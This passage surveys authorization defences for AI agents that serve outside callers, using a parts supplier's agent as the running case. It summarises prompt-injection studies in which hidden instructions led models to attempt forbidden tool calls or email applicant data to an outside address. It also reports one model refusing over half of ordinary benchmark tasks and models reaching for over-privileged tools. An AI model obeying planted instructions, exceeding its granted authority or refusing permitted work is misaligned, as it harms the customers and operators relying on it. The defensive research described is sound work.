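Telling the model how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and repeated the test on eight models. The notes cut the premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while similar notes about response times did not help. But most models still used a powerful tool after each ordinary tool had failed once, although a second try would have worked. In the model that improved most, adding an instruction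 to follow least privilege raised the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%, so it still failed or used excessive authority in about half its tasks. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that the notes complement enforcement but cannot replace it.

The supplier can use tool gating to fix request (c), the quote that depends on confidential cost prices. The agent currently reads the costs and works out the quote itself. The supplier could instead give it a narrow tool that takes a part number and a quantity and returns only a price. Ordinary code behind the tool would read the cost, so the cost would never enter the conversation and no caller could get the model to reveal it. This makes (c) safe unless callers can infer the cost from the price, as they can with a fixed markup.

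Tools that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. One proposed rule is that no agent should have all three. The supplier's agent can't follow this rule because it reads customers' orders, receives messages from outside and replies to the people who wrote them. The same is true of any agent that answers outsiders' questions about private records.

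### Which credentials the tools carry

All the agent's tools share one service account. The supplier could give each tool its own account, so that the lookup tool could only read orders, the quoting tool could only read costs, and the refund tool could only issue refunds. A flaw in the lookup tool would no longer expose the cost prices.

Hartman points out in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that an agent may still have too much access when each of its credentials follows least privilege, because together they can give it a range of access that nobody would have granted to a single account. Hartman proposes a credential broker, a service that keeps the real credentials and lends the agent temporary ones. One part of the broker decides whether a request fits the policy and has no access to credentials. The other part issues credentials only when it receives a signed approval. In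 Hartman's example, an agent that monitors cloud systems gets a token that can only read performance data and expires after 60 seconds. The agent has to ask again before querying a database or sending a message, and risky requests wait for a person to review them.

Hartman argues that an attacker who takes over this agent halfway through gets one read-only token that is about to expire. That is true if the attacker steals the token, but a manipulated agent can ask the broker for the next one, and the broker has little reason to refuse a request that is part of the agent's usual work. Hartman would also have the broker watch for unusual behavior, but looking up an order is normal for the supplier's agent. The design is Hartman's own draft standard, and the article gives no test results.

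A short-lived token would not stop request (b). If the token can read any order, 60 seconds is enough time to read another customer's order.

### Which values a call may contain

Tool gating determines whether the agent may issue refunds at all. Deciding whether it may refund $4,000 on order 4417 to a particular account requires per-call authorization, which checks each action, with its actual values, before the system carries it out. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examined whether popular software for building agents does this.

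Mellafe Zuvic audited fixed versions of the public source code for LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. The audit examined whether the software checks the values in a call requested by the model against a policy before running the call, and refuses the call if the check fails. None of the four does this by default.

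LangChain looks up the tool the model named and runs it with the model's inputs. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but can't rely on these to block it. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists, then passes on the model's inputs. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns a "not found" result to the model and doesn't treat the request as a security event. Stripe's toolkit lets developers choose the permitted actions and restrict the underlying key, but within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and redirect address the model supplied.

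These findings concern defaults, and a developer can add a check. Mellafe Zuvic does not claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the products. The audit did not cover the internals of Stripe's remote service, which may check more. Still, a supplier that builds its agent with one of these packages and changes nothing will have tool gating without per-call authorization.

How much this matters depends on how often models attempt unauthorized calls. In a companion test, Mellafe Zuvic tried to get 27 models to make such calls by hiding instructions in the material they read. The instructions presented the forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. The mean rate of attempts was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Some models in each group differed greatly from their group's average. GPT-4o-mini attempted the forbidden call every time, and Gemini 3.1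 Pro never did. The wording of the instruction also mattered. Mistral Large attempted the call in 2.7% of trials when the instruction was crude and in 45.9% when it seemed to be part of the task.

These rates count attempts, because the test environment blocked every action. The scenarios lasted one turn and came from a single author's collection, and Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the comparison between the two groups. There is also no evidence about which models businesses use for this work. But a company that answers routine questions all day has a reason to choose a cheap model, so the higher figure is probably more relevant for many called agents.

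Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a piece of ordinary code between the model and its tools. It makes five checks in this order:

1. Scope: the policy must list the tool. A tool that is missing or has a misspelled name fails.
2. Authorization: restricted values must be on their lists of permitted values.
3. Money ceiling: the amount must be a finite number between zero and the limit.
4. Idempotency: where the policy requires it, the call must come with a key that identifies this particular action, so that a repeated request doesn't pay twice.
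5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows only calls that have passed every check, and it treats any error as a refusal.

For the supplier, the list in check 2 would contain the bank accounts on file. Request (d) passes the scope check because the agent may issue refunds, but it fails the authorization check because the account isn't on the list. The rule also blocks refunds to an honest customer who has just changed banks, until somebody at the supplier updates the record.

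Such code is easy to get wrong. The money check in an early ScopeGate prototype refused amounts above the ceiling, but it let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value for which any greater-than or less-than comparison is false. The corrected check accepts an amount only if it is within the permitted range, so it rejects NaN.

In the evaluation, Mellafe Zuvic first tested a fixed, compromised model output that called for changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change, while ScopeGate blocked the same call. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, which included invisible characters, lookalike letters and wrong data types. Next, an AI attacker received the reason for each refusal and could adjust its approach over 40 rounds. All 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

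The payments were simulated, and the same person wrote the gate and the tests. Ten legitimate calls are little evidence of how often the gate would obstruct real customers. If it wrongly refused one legitimate call in five, all ten would still pass about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). The payout test was also easy in one respect, because its permitted list contained one account, while the supplier's would contain one for each of its 200 customers.

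### Keeping the policy out of the model's reach

A caller can influence everything the model writes. If the model also wrote the list of permitted accounts, a message that led it to propose the wrong account could also lead it to add that account to the list. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires the policy to come from the operator, through a channel the model cannot influence, and to stay fixed during the conversation. No part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly or before the conversation began.

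The supplier could easily break this rule by accident. Suppose it gives the agent a tool for updating customers' bank details, much as Meta apparently let its assistant attach new email addresses. A caller could ask the agent to record a new account and then refund money to it, and the refund would pass every check because the account is on file. The supplier therefore has to accept new accounts only through its staff or some other process the agent can't operate.

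*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) is about agents that leak private data through tool calls. Its monitor takes the permitted destination from the tool's registration and the purpose from the active task, so a destination or label that the model makes up doesn't affect the monitor's decision.

The strict rule requires an operator to foresee every legitimate action. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tries to avoid this by having a separate model write the permissions for each task. This model receives only the authenticated user's request and trusted tool descriptions, never emails or web pages. If the user asks to pay a named company $100, the permission covers one payment of that amount to that company. Ordinary code then checks each call against the permission, and it blocks the payment if an email has tricked the agent into changing the recipient, even if the tool and the amount are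 right. If the task needs an unforeseen step, another isolated model can approve it.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while attackers plant instructions in what the agents read. ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero and the share of ordinary tasks completed from 66.3% to 64.3%. On another benchmark, 29.4% of attacks that unfold over many steps still succeeded against ToolFence.

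The design suits an employee's assistant better than the supplier's agent, because it assumes that the authenticated user decides where the money goes. If the supplier treats the purchasing agent as that user, the permission would be based on request (d) and would cover the suspicious new account named there. The operator could prevent this with fixed rules, which ToolFence also accepts, but those rules would have to do what ScopeGate's list does.

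### How long an authorization lasts

Permission to issue refunds can last as long as the agent's service account, or it can cover a single call. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' authorization rules, an optional permit covers one operation with exact values, and the system marks the permit as used before the tool runs. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* links each approval to a digital fingerprint of the complete call, so changing any value cancels the approval. These measures prevent an agent from using approval for one refund to issue a different one, or to issue the same one twice.

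Single-use permissions are inconvenient for repetitive work. They are one form of what the Frontier Model Forum calls "adaptive least privilege", in which an agent gets a permission when a task needs it and loses it immediately afterward. The Forum lists this as an open research question, partly because much of an agent's value lies in recurring tasks. The supplier's staff would not want to approve every order lookup, though they might accept approving refunds to new accounts.

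Limits on single calls also don't restrict their total. ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each payment, so twenty refunds of $5,000 on twenty different orders would all pass, although they total $100,000. Surapani and colleagues name the lack of limits on such totals as one of the main gaps in current authorization systems. The supplier could cap total daily refunds, but then one caller could use up the cap and block everyone else's refunds.

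Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, a paper from September, tested how much single-use permission contributes to security. They built a chain of four components that acted on a database of 1,000 email records:

- The Supervisor, which is ordinary code, passed tasks along in a fixed order.
- The Researcher, a language model, retrieved information.
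- The Validator, also a language model, approved or rejected each action.
- The Executor carried out approved actions.

Before acting, the Executor could require a single-use token signed with a secret key and valid only for the current task. It could also look up independently whether the policy allowed the action on the records concerned. There were 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and the researchers ran the main tests three times.

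One attack replaced the Validator with code that forged approvals and had the secret key. Every unsafe action went through with both checks off, and none did with both on, even though the attacker still controlled the Validator.

In the other attack, the Researcher read a document stating that the action already had approval. No unsafe action went through, with or without the checks, because the Validator did not accept the claim. But the claim also led it to reject 59.3% of the legitimate tasks with the checks off and 49.1% with them on, a difference within the range of chance. An additional model call that removed such claims before they reached the Validator cut wrongful rejections to 7.4%.

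Safin and colleagues then repeated the forged-approval attack with one check at a time. The signed token alone did no better than no defence, and the policy check alone did as well as both together. This is expected, because the attacker had the key and could sign anything. As they write, "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". Tokens should still stop an attacker who lacks the key from forging an approval or reusing an old one, but the experiment did not test that.

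The study's results for the policy check have other limits. In most of the tests, the policy matched the labels that the researchers used for scoring, so perfect enforcement was nearly guaranteed. A separate policy written without the labels gave the same protection, but the same team wrote both policies. The researchers also compared the checks in a single run with one model.

Suppose the supplier's agent approves refunds and sends a signed token to a finance agent that pays them. A caller who persuades the supplier's agent to approve a bad refund gets a genuine token for it without having to steal a key. The token proves only that the supplier's agent approved the refund, so the finance agent needs another way to check whether the refund was due.

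### Tracking where each value came from

The checks so far cover a value's content but not its source, even though the source is often what makes a value suspicious. An account number in the supplier's records deserves more trust than one in an order's comments field. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks where each value came from.

In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe how CaMeL works. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a short program that sets out the steps of the task. This model never sees untrusted content. When the program needs information from an email or document, it calls a "quarantined" model, which can read the content but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a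 policy that can use these tags to refuse the call.

CaMeL calls the tags "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's tokens, they grant no rights. They describe a piece of data, and the policy uses that description to determine what may be done with the data.

Suppose a manager at the supplier asks the agent to refund the customer for order 4417, and a stranger has put a bank account number in the order's comments. The program already specifies a single refund, so text in the comments can't add a second payment. The quarantined model might still mistake the stranger's account number for the customer's. But the tag would show that the number came from a comment, and a policy that accepts only accounts from the customer's record would block the payment. This defends against the kind of attack in Rajani and colleagues' example, where the attacker supplied the data, the copied value 42, but not the instruction.

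The separation makes agents less useful. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured this loss in systems where one agent gives work to several others. They ran five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and on MultiAgentDojo, their own version of AgentDojo. The figures are the percentages of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

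| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 91.1 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 78.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 76.3 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 13.4 |

Fable 5 refused more than half of the tasks on MultiAgentDojo, apparently because they looked like a security test, and its figures there leave out the refused tasks. On AssetOpsBench the average loss was 21.6 points, and 13.4 for the two strongest models. Better models seem to lose less, but not consistently, since Fable 5 lost far more than GPT-5.5 there. Li and colleagues also found a large drop on AgentDojo, where Qwen3-max completed 43.1% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 66.3% without it. In a subset of tasks they timed, CaMeL took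 almost 13 times as long as an agent without a defence.

Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model must write its program before it sees any data, and the need for another step sometimes becomes clear only halfway through a task. An ordinary agent would add the step, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without any policies on the tags, so a business that added policies might see more failures.

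Researchers have since tried to improve CaMeL. Before the program runs, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues maps its possible paths and checks them against rules that cover the whole task, such as a rule that no refund may happen before a check of the account. If a path breaks a rule, the system shows the model that path and asks for a corrected program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the separation to agents that operate a computer. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which data with an untrusted label provably cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that this work also found a gap in CaMeL's tracking, where a value can keep its trusted label even when an untrusted condition determined it, for example through a branch of the program that did not run.

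Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different weakness, which matters more for an agent that other agents call. They gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection and asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to send the data to an outside address. That agent and the coordinating agent both kept to their programs, but the coordinator put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. The notification agent treated the whole message, including the planted instruction, as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

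Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately, so that the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data. On MultiAgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average.

This repair works only if one organization controls every agent and the top agent serves a trusted user. Neither condition holds when a customer's purchasing agent contacts the supplier. The supplier can't make the customer's vendor adopt multi-CaMeL. Even if the vendor did, the called agent would still treat the caller's instructions as its user's. In request (b) the caller openly asks for another customer's order, so the privileged model would write a program that looks up the order and returns it, and CaMeL would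 run that program unless a policy on who may read the order stopped it.

### What an agent for 200 customers must still be able to do

Request (b) still succeeds even if the supplier adopts the narrow quoting tool, a separate account for each tool, the list of bank accounts and single-use permission for refunds, because none of these limits the lookup tool's access to orders.

A refund can also go wrong. Customer 88 could request a $4,000 refund on someone else's order, 4418, and have it sent to customer 88's own account. The account is on file and the amount is below the ceiling. ScopeGate checks each value against a separate list, so it accepts any customer's account with any customer's order.

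The supplier can close this gap without knowing who is calling, by requiring the refund account to belong to the customer who placed the order. The caller could still cause an unwanted refund to a stranger but couldn't collect the money. There is no equivalent fix for (b), because the answer goes to whoever asked the question and the lookup call doesn't record who that is, so code has no recipient to compare with the order.

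Least privilege cannot solve the confused deputy problem here, because the agent has to serve every customer. During any one conversation, 99.5% of the orders it can read belong to other customers. The supplier should remove every permission that no customer's request requires, but the agent will still hold the authority it needs to serve the other 199 customers.

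## Limiting the agent's authority by who is calling

The supplier's agent can read 10,000 orders, of which customer 88 placed 50. When customer 88 asks for order 4418, which belongs to somebody else, the supplier's code has to check who is asking, and none of the limits described so far do that.

### A rule with three parts

An agent that serves outside callers should take an action only if the action falls within all of these:

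1. what the operator has granted the agent;
2. what the operator allows for this caller;
3. what the task needs.

The agent may act only within G ∩ P ∩ T, the overlap of three sets of permissions. G is what the operator grants the agent, P is what the operator allows for the caller, and T is what the task needs. Each set can only remove permissions. For order lookups, G contains all 10,000 orders and P contains customer 88's 50 orders. If the customer has asked about order 4417, T contains only that order.

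T gives little protection against a dishonest caller, because the caller writes the request that defines the task. It helps when the caller is honest but someone else's text gets into the conversation. If customer 88 asks about order 4417 and a hidden note in the order's comments tells the agent to refund three other orders, P may permit the refunds but T does not. A model may have to work out what the task needs, as in ToolFence, and it will sometimes get this wrong. But even if it greatly overestimates what the task needs, the agent still can't exceed G and P.

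If each customer also has a login to the supplier's website, where it can see its own orders but can't see cost prices or issue refunds, the supplier could set P to that direct access. The agent would then do nothing for a customer that the customer couldn't do alone. Alternatively, the supplier could set P to whatever it is willing to have the agent do for that customer.

| Request | P is the caller's own access | P is what the agent may do for the caller |
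|---|---|---|
| (a) Status of its own order | Allow | Allow |
| (b) Status of another customer's order | Refuse | Refuse |
| (c) Quote based on confidential costs | Refuse | Allow, without showing the costs |
| (d) Refund to an unfamiliar account | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refund to the caller's account on file | Refuse | Allow, up to $5,000 |

If P is the caller's direct access, the access test becomes a permission with the same fault. It stops (b), but it also stops every quote and refund, so the agent could do little more than repeat what is on the website. This works better for an employee's assistant, since the employee's own login usually covers the work. If P is what the agent may do for the caller, the limit is closer to the purpose test, except that the supplier writes the purposes down in advance.

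The supplier doesn't need 200 separate lists for this, because a few rules with the caller as a variable are enough:

- Look up an order if it belongs to the caller.
- Quote a price for any part, and return only the price.
- Refund an order if it belongs to the caller, the money goes to an account on the caller's record, and the amount is no more than the caller paid and no more than $5,000.

The refund rule also closes a gap left by the list of permitted accounts. Customer 88 can no longer trigger a refund on order 4418, even one that would go to the order's real owner.

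These rules work only if the customer number comes from the login system and not from the model. The model supplies the order number, and the supplier's code adds the customer number from the session. If customer 88 asks for order 4418, which belongs to another customer, the code searches for that order among customer 88's orders and finds nothing. The caller can't change this by persuading the model, because the model never fills in the customer number. The other customer's record also never enters the conversation, so the model can't leak it later.

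### Amazon's external ID

Cloud computing companies met this problem years before AI agents did. AWS's *The confused deputy problem*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, describes an invented company, Example Corp, that monitors other companies' cloud spending. To do this it needs access to each customer's AWS account. A customer grants access by creating a role, which is a set of permissions that a trusted outsider can take on temporarily. Without further precautions, the following can happen:

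1. Customer A creates a role, allows Example Corp's account to use it, and gives Example Corp the role's name.
2. Example Corp presents the name to AWS, gets temporary credentials and reads A's spending.
3. Customer B signs up and gives Example Corp the name of A's role as if it were B's own. B may have learned or guessed the name, which isn't a secret.
4. Example Corp uses A's role while working for B.

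Without an external ID, AWS checks only that the request comes from Example Corp, just as the order database checks only the service account. The external ID also identifies the customer Example Corp is acting for. Example Corp assigns each customer a unique number, say 12345 for A and 67890 for B. A adds a condition to its role so that AWS accepts a request to use the role only if it includes 12345. If B submits the name of A's role, Example Corp sends that name to AWS with 67890, because B made the request, and AWS refuses.

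Example Corp has to choose the numbers itself, because if customers chose their own, B could choose A's. The numbers don't have to be secret, since B can't control which number Example Corp sends.

The role's name is like (SYSX)BILL in Hardy's example. Hardy replaced names with capabilities, but Amazon kept the names and had the deputy state whom it is working for, so B can still name A's role but gains nothing by doing so.

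The external ID protects A only if Example Corp always sends the right number and A adds the condition. FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access* quotes older research by the security company Praetorian, which found that 37% of 90 vendors had not implemented the external ID correctly. AWS now advises companies like Example Corp to try using a new customer's role without the correct number, and not to store the role's name if the attempt succeeds. The parts supplier could test its own agent in the same way, by logging in as one customer, asking for another's order and checking that the database rejects the request.

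Amazon's own services can also become confused deputies. CloudTrail, which records activity in an AWS account, can write its logs to a storage area in a different account. If the storage owner allows all writes from CloudTrail, a stranger who knows the storage area's name can configure CloudTrail to write there too. This closely resembles the Tymshare case. To prevent it, Amazon's services include in each request the account, organization or resource they are acting for, and the owner can require particular values. An example policy from AWS accepts CloudTrail's logs only when CloudTrail is acting for one named account.

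Each of Example Corp's customers owns its AWS account and can add a condition to it. The supplier's customers can't protect themselves this way because the supplier owns the whole order database. Customer 89 can't put a condition on order 4418, so the supplier has to add the conditions for all its customers.

### Tokens that name two parties

In OAuth, an authorization server issues the tokens that other services accept. An extension to OAuth, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones and colleagues, 2020), also known as RFC 8693, lets a service trade a token it has received for a new one that it can use elsewhere. For request (a), the exchange could run as follows:

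1. The purchasing agent sends its request with a token that identifies customer 88.
2. The code around the supplier's agent sends this token to the supplier's authorization server, with proof of the agent's own identity, and asks for a token for the order database.
3. The authorization server checks both and issues a new token. Its "subject" is customer 88, and its "actor" is the supplier's agent.
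4. The database reads both names and applies the rules for that combination.

Jones and colleagues call this delegation and contrast it with impersonation, in which the new token names only the customer and the database can't distinguish the agent from the customer. The choice affects how the supplier can define P. Under impersonation, the agent has at most the customer's rights, so it can't read cost prices for a quote. Under delegation, the supplier can write a rule for the agent and customer together, such as "the agent may read costs when preparing a quote for a customer". Karp's objection to logging in as the caller also applies to impersonation, though a token can limit the impersonation by scope, by time or to a single use.

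A token can also contain a "may act" statement, which names a party allowed to act for the subject. If customer 88's token names the supplier's agent, the authorization server can refuse to let any other program exchange it. Jones and colleagues warn that a server that doesn't check who is asking will let anyone holding a stolen token exchange it.

The standard doesn't require the database to apply the three-part rule, however. It leaves access policy to each deployment and lets the authorization server decide whether to name both parties. Permissions are also coarse. When a program asks for several permissions at several services, the request covers every combination. A token for reading and paying at both the order database and the payment system grants four rights, although the agent may need only to read orders and make payments. A typical permission such as "read orders" also doesn't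 distinguish (a) from (b). The database can make that distinction if it uses the customer's name in the token.

### Tokens for one recipient

Anyone who holds an ordinary OAuth token can use it. If the purchasing agent sends the supplier a token that is also valid at the customer's bank, the supplier's agent could use it there. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707; Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020) lets a program specify where it intends to use a token, so that the authorization server can make the token valid only there. A program can name several recipients, but then any of them can use the token at the others.

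They also discuss services that host several customers. If each customer's data has its own address, a program can request a token that works only at that address. A supplier could block (b) this way by giving each customer a separate address for its orders. The parts supplier has one address and one lookup tool for everyone, so a token that is valid only at the order database is valid for every order in it, unless the database also checks the customer's name.

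The Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose current version dates from 28 July 2026, includes these tokens in its rules. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an MCP server, the program that offers the tools, to reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for that MCP server. If the MCP server then calls another service, it must get a separate token for that service and must not forward the one it received.

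Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains the ban on forwarding tokens. A service that receives a forwarded token may treat it as if it came from the MCP server, or assume that the MCP server has already checked it. The logs may then attribute the request to the wrong party. Forwarding could also let a caller bypass controls that the MCP server was supposed to apply, such as a limit on the number of requests.

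These rules have a large exception, because authorization is optional in MCP. Servers that communicate over the web and support authorization should follow the protocol's *Authorization* specification, while servers that run as local programs take their credentials from the computer they run on. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. The study also tested 119 servers with OAuth, and all of them had at least one authentication flaw.

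### MCP's version of the confused deputy

Model Context Protocol uses "confused deputy" for a specific attack on proxies, which are MCP servers that connect many client programs to somebody else's service. The service knows the proxy under one fixed ID, whichever client is behind it. The attack has these steps:

1. A user connects to the service through the proxy and approves the access. The service stores a cookie in the user's browser to record the approval.
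2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, giving the attacker's own web address as the place to send replies.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a new connection for this client.
4. When the user clicks the link, the service finds the cookie and skips the approval screen.
5. The proxy sends a code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token.

The attacker can now use the service as that user. The user approved the proxy, and the service can't detect that the proxy is working for a different client. The protocol therefore requires the proxy to get each user's approval for each client before contacting the service, and to record these approvals. The July version discourages the registration method used in step 2, but servers that still support it remain open to the attack.

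The remedy protects a user from a strange client, but it would not stop request (b), because customer 88's purchasing agent is a genuine client that the customer has approved, and the problem is what it asks for. The guidance on data kept between calls is more relevant. When an MCP server has to remember something, such as a shopping cart, it gives the client an identifier to send back, and an attacker might guess someone else's identifier. Under the Model Context Protocol, servers must not accept the identifier as proof of identity. The guidance recommends storing the data under the user's ID and the identifier together, with the user's ID taken from the verified token. In the supplier's case, the agent would look up "88:4418" instead of "4418" and find nothing.

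Hardy's approach was nearly the reverse of limiting authority by who is calling, since holding a capability is enough to use it. That is safer in an operating system, where a program can't forge a capability, than in a conversation with a language model, where an identifier is ordinary text that can end up in a reply or a log.

### What A2A leaves to the called agent

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) reached version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, and two descriptions of how it handles authorization seem to conflict. *Agent-to-agent (A2A) communication*, a guide from AuthZed, which sells authorization software, reports that version 1.0 deliberately leaves out built-in authorization. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, reports that the specification requires an authorization check on every operation.

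Both can be right, because the operations in question are the protocol's own, such as listing, reading and cancelling tasks. If customer 88 asks for a list of tasks, the supplier's agent must return only those that customer 88 may see. It must also check access before running any query that could reveal whether a particular task exists. These rules protect customer 89's conversations with the agent, but the protocol doesn't define what the agent may look up while working on customer 88's task, which is the failure in (b).

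*Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a guide for businesses, leaves that decision to whoever builds the called agent. It suggests controlling access by skill, a service that an agent advertises on its card, and enforcing authorization again before the agent reads sensitive data or takes a sensitive action. Control by skill alone wouldn't help the supplier, since (a) and (b) use the same "order status" skill.

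The guide also describes the agent as a "gatekeeper". The check belongs in the code that runs the tools, although a developer could take "gatekeeper" to mean that the model should decide. MCP has a similar division. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the authorization server establishes who is calling and what they were granted, and the MCP server still enforces its own local policy.

### When the called agent calls another

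The supplier's agent may need help from other agents, each with its own authority. Suppose it passes refunds to a finance agent, which also pays the supplier's bills and can send up to $50,000. If the finance agent receives only an instruction to pay $4,000 to a certain account, it applies its own $50,000 limit, and the $5,000 ceiling and customer 88's list of accounts no longer apply.

The three-part rule therefore needs a grant for every agent in the chain. With two agents it becomes G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ P ∩ T, where G₁ is what the supplier granted the first agent and G₂ is what it granted the second. To apply this, the payment system needs several facts to arrive with the request:

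- the party it is for, here customer 88;
- the agents that have handled it;
- the limits that still apply, such as the amount and the permitted accounts;
- the task and the time when permission ends;
- the source of any value that matters, such as an account number that came from the caller's message.

In token exchange, each new token can contain the previous actor inside the current one, so the payment system could receive a token for customer 88 with the finance agent as current actor and the supplier's agent as an earlier one. But the standard by Jones and colleagues allows access decisions to depend only on the token's main contents and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the payment system can't use the fact that the request passed through the customer-facing agent as a reason to apply the $5,000 ceiling. The authorization server has to write the ceiling into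 the new token that the finance agent requests. The standard lets the server issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to.

A June 2026 draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), notes that token exchange has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors over several exchanges. It proposes six ways to do this, which differ in how much of the chain each party reveals. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent the actors, so that different companies' systems can interpret them alike.

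A second agent may also belong to another company. To answer (a), the supplier's agent might ask a freight carrier's agent where the crate is. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a request can cross from one company to another. The supplier's agent first gets a signed statement from the supplier's authorization server, addressed to the carrier's authorization server. It then presents the statement to the carrier's server, which checks the signature and issues its own token. By August 2026 the standard was waiting for final editing before publication.

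Names and permissions may have to change at the boundary. Customer 88 might be "consignee 5103" in the carrier's records, so one of the two servers has to translate the name. The supplier should also leave out information the carrier doesn't need, such as the customer's refund limit. Schwenkschuster and colleagues add that the servers must check that the new permissions are no broader than the old ones, and that both companies must agree on what each permission means. If "read shipment" covers only the location at the supplier but the full contents list at the carrier, the request gains authority when it crosses the boundary, even though every signature is valid.

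### Withdrawing permission midway

Suppose a customer withdraws its purchasing agent's permission after discovering that someone has taken over the agent. The supplier's agent may already have exchanged the customer's token for another one. According to Jones and colleagues, an exchange is a single event that doesn't closely link the two tokens. Cancelling the first therefore doesn't cancel the second unless the system is built to do so.

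The delay before a withdrawal takes effect can grow with each hop. In this example, tokens last an hour and the authorization server doesn't check for withdrawals. The purchasing agent gets its token at 10:00. The supplier's agent exchanges it at 10:59 for one that lasts until 11:59, and the finance agent exchanges that at 11:58 for one that lasts until 12:58. If the customer withdraws permission just after 10:00, it still lasts almost three more hours. In general, a chain of n tokens that each last L can last up to nL. If the server never lets a new token expire later than the one it came from, all three expire by 11:00. Even without that limit, three one-minute tokens last at most three minutes.

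Agents that work on long tasks, however, need access for hours or days. One solution is a refresh token, which a program can use to get new access tokens without asking the user again. The July version of MCP clarifies how to request refresh tokens, and the Agentic AI Foundation presents this as support for long-running agents. For requests between companies, Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise the receiving company against issuing refresh tokens, since a program could otherwise keep its access after the user has logged out at their own company.

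The supplier also has to decide when permission must be valid. If its agent approves a refund at 10:00 and permission is withdrawn before the finance agent is due to pay at 10:05, only a check at the time of payment stops it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of checking every access when it happens supports this later check. It requires one more lookup and cannot recover money already paid.

### What existing systems lack

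Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examine how much of this protection current software provides. They assume that an attacker fully controls what the model writes, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority it received. They derive eight requirements from four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions through prompt injection, and a compromised subagent with too much authority. They then rate software and standards against each requirement.

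The table shows some of their ratings. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are packages for building agents. Macaroons are tokens to which any holder can add restrictions that later holders can't remove.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP authorization | Token exchange | Macaroons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step traceable to a person's grant | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | No | No | Partly | Yes |
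| Tokens work only for their rightful holder | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Short-lived tokens | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Automatic replacement of keys | No | No | No | No |
| Withdrawal reaches every checkpoint | No | No | No | Partly |
| Complete log that resists tampering | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Decisions made outside the model | No | Partly | No | Yes |

None of the nine standards they rated meets every requirement. They also found no standard for delegation between agents that requires the token at each step to be narrower in scope than the last, tied to its holder, short-lived and checked outside the model.

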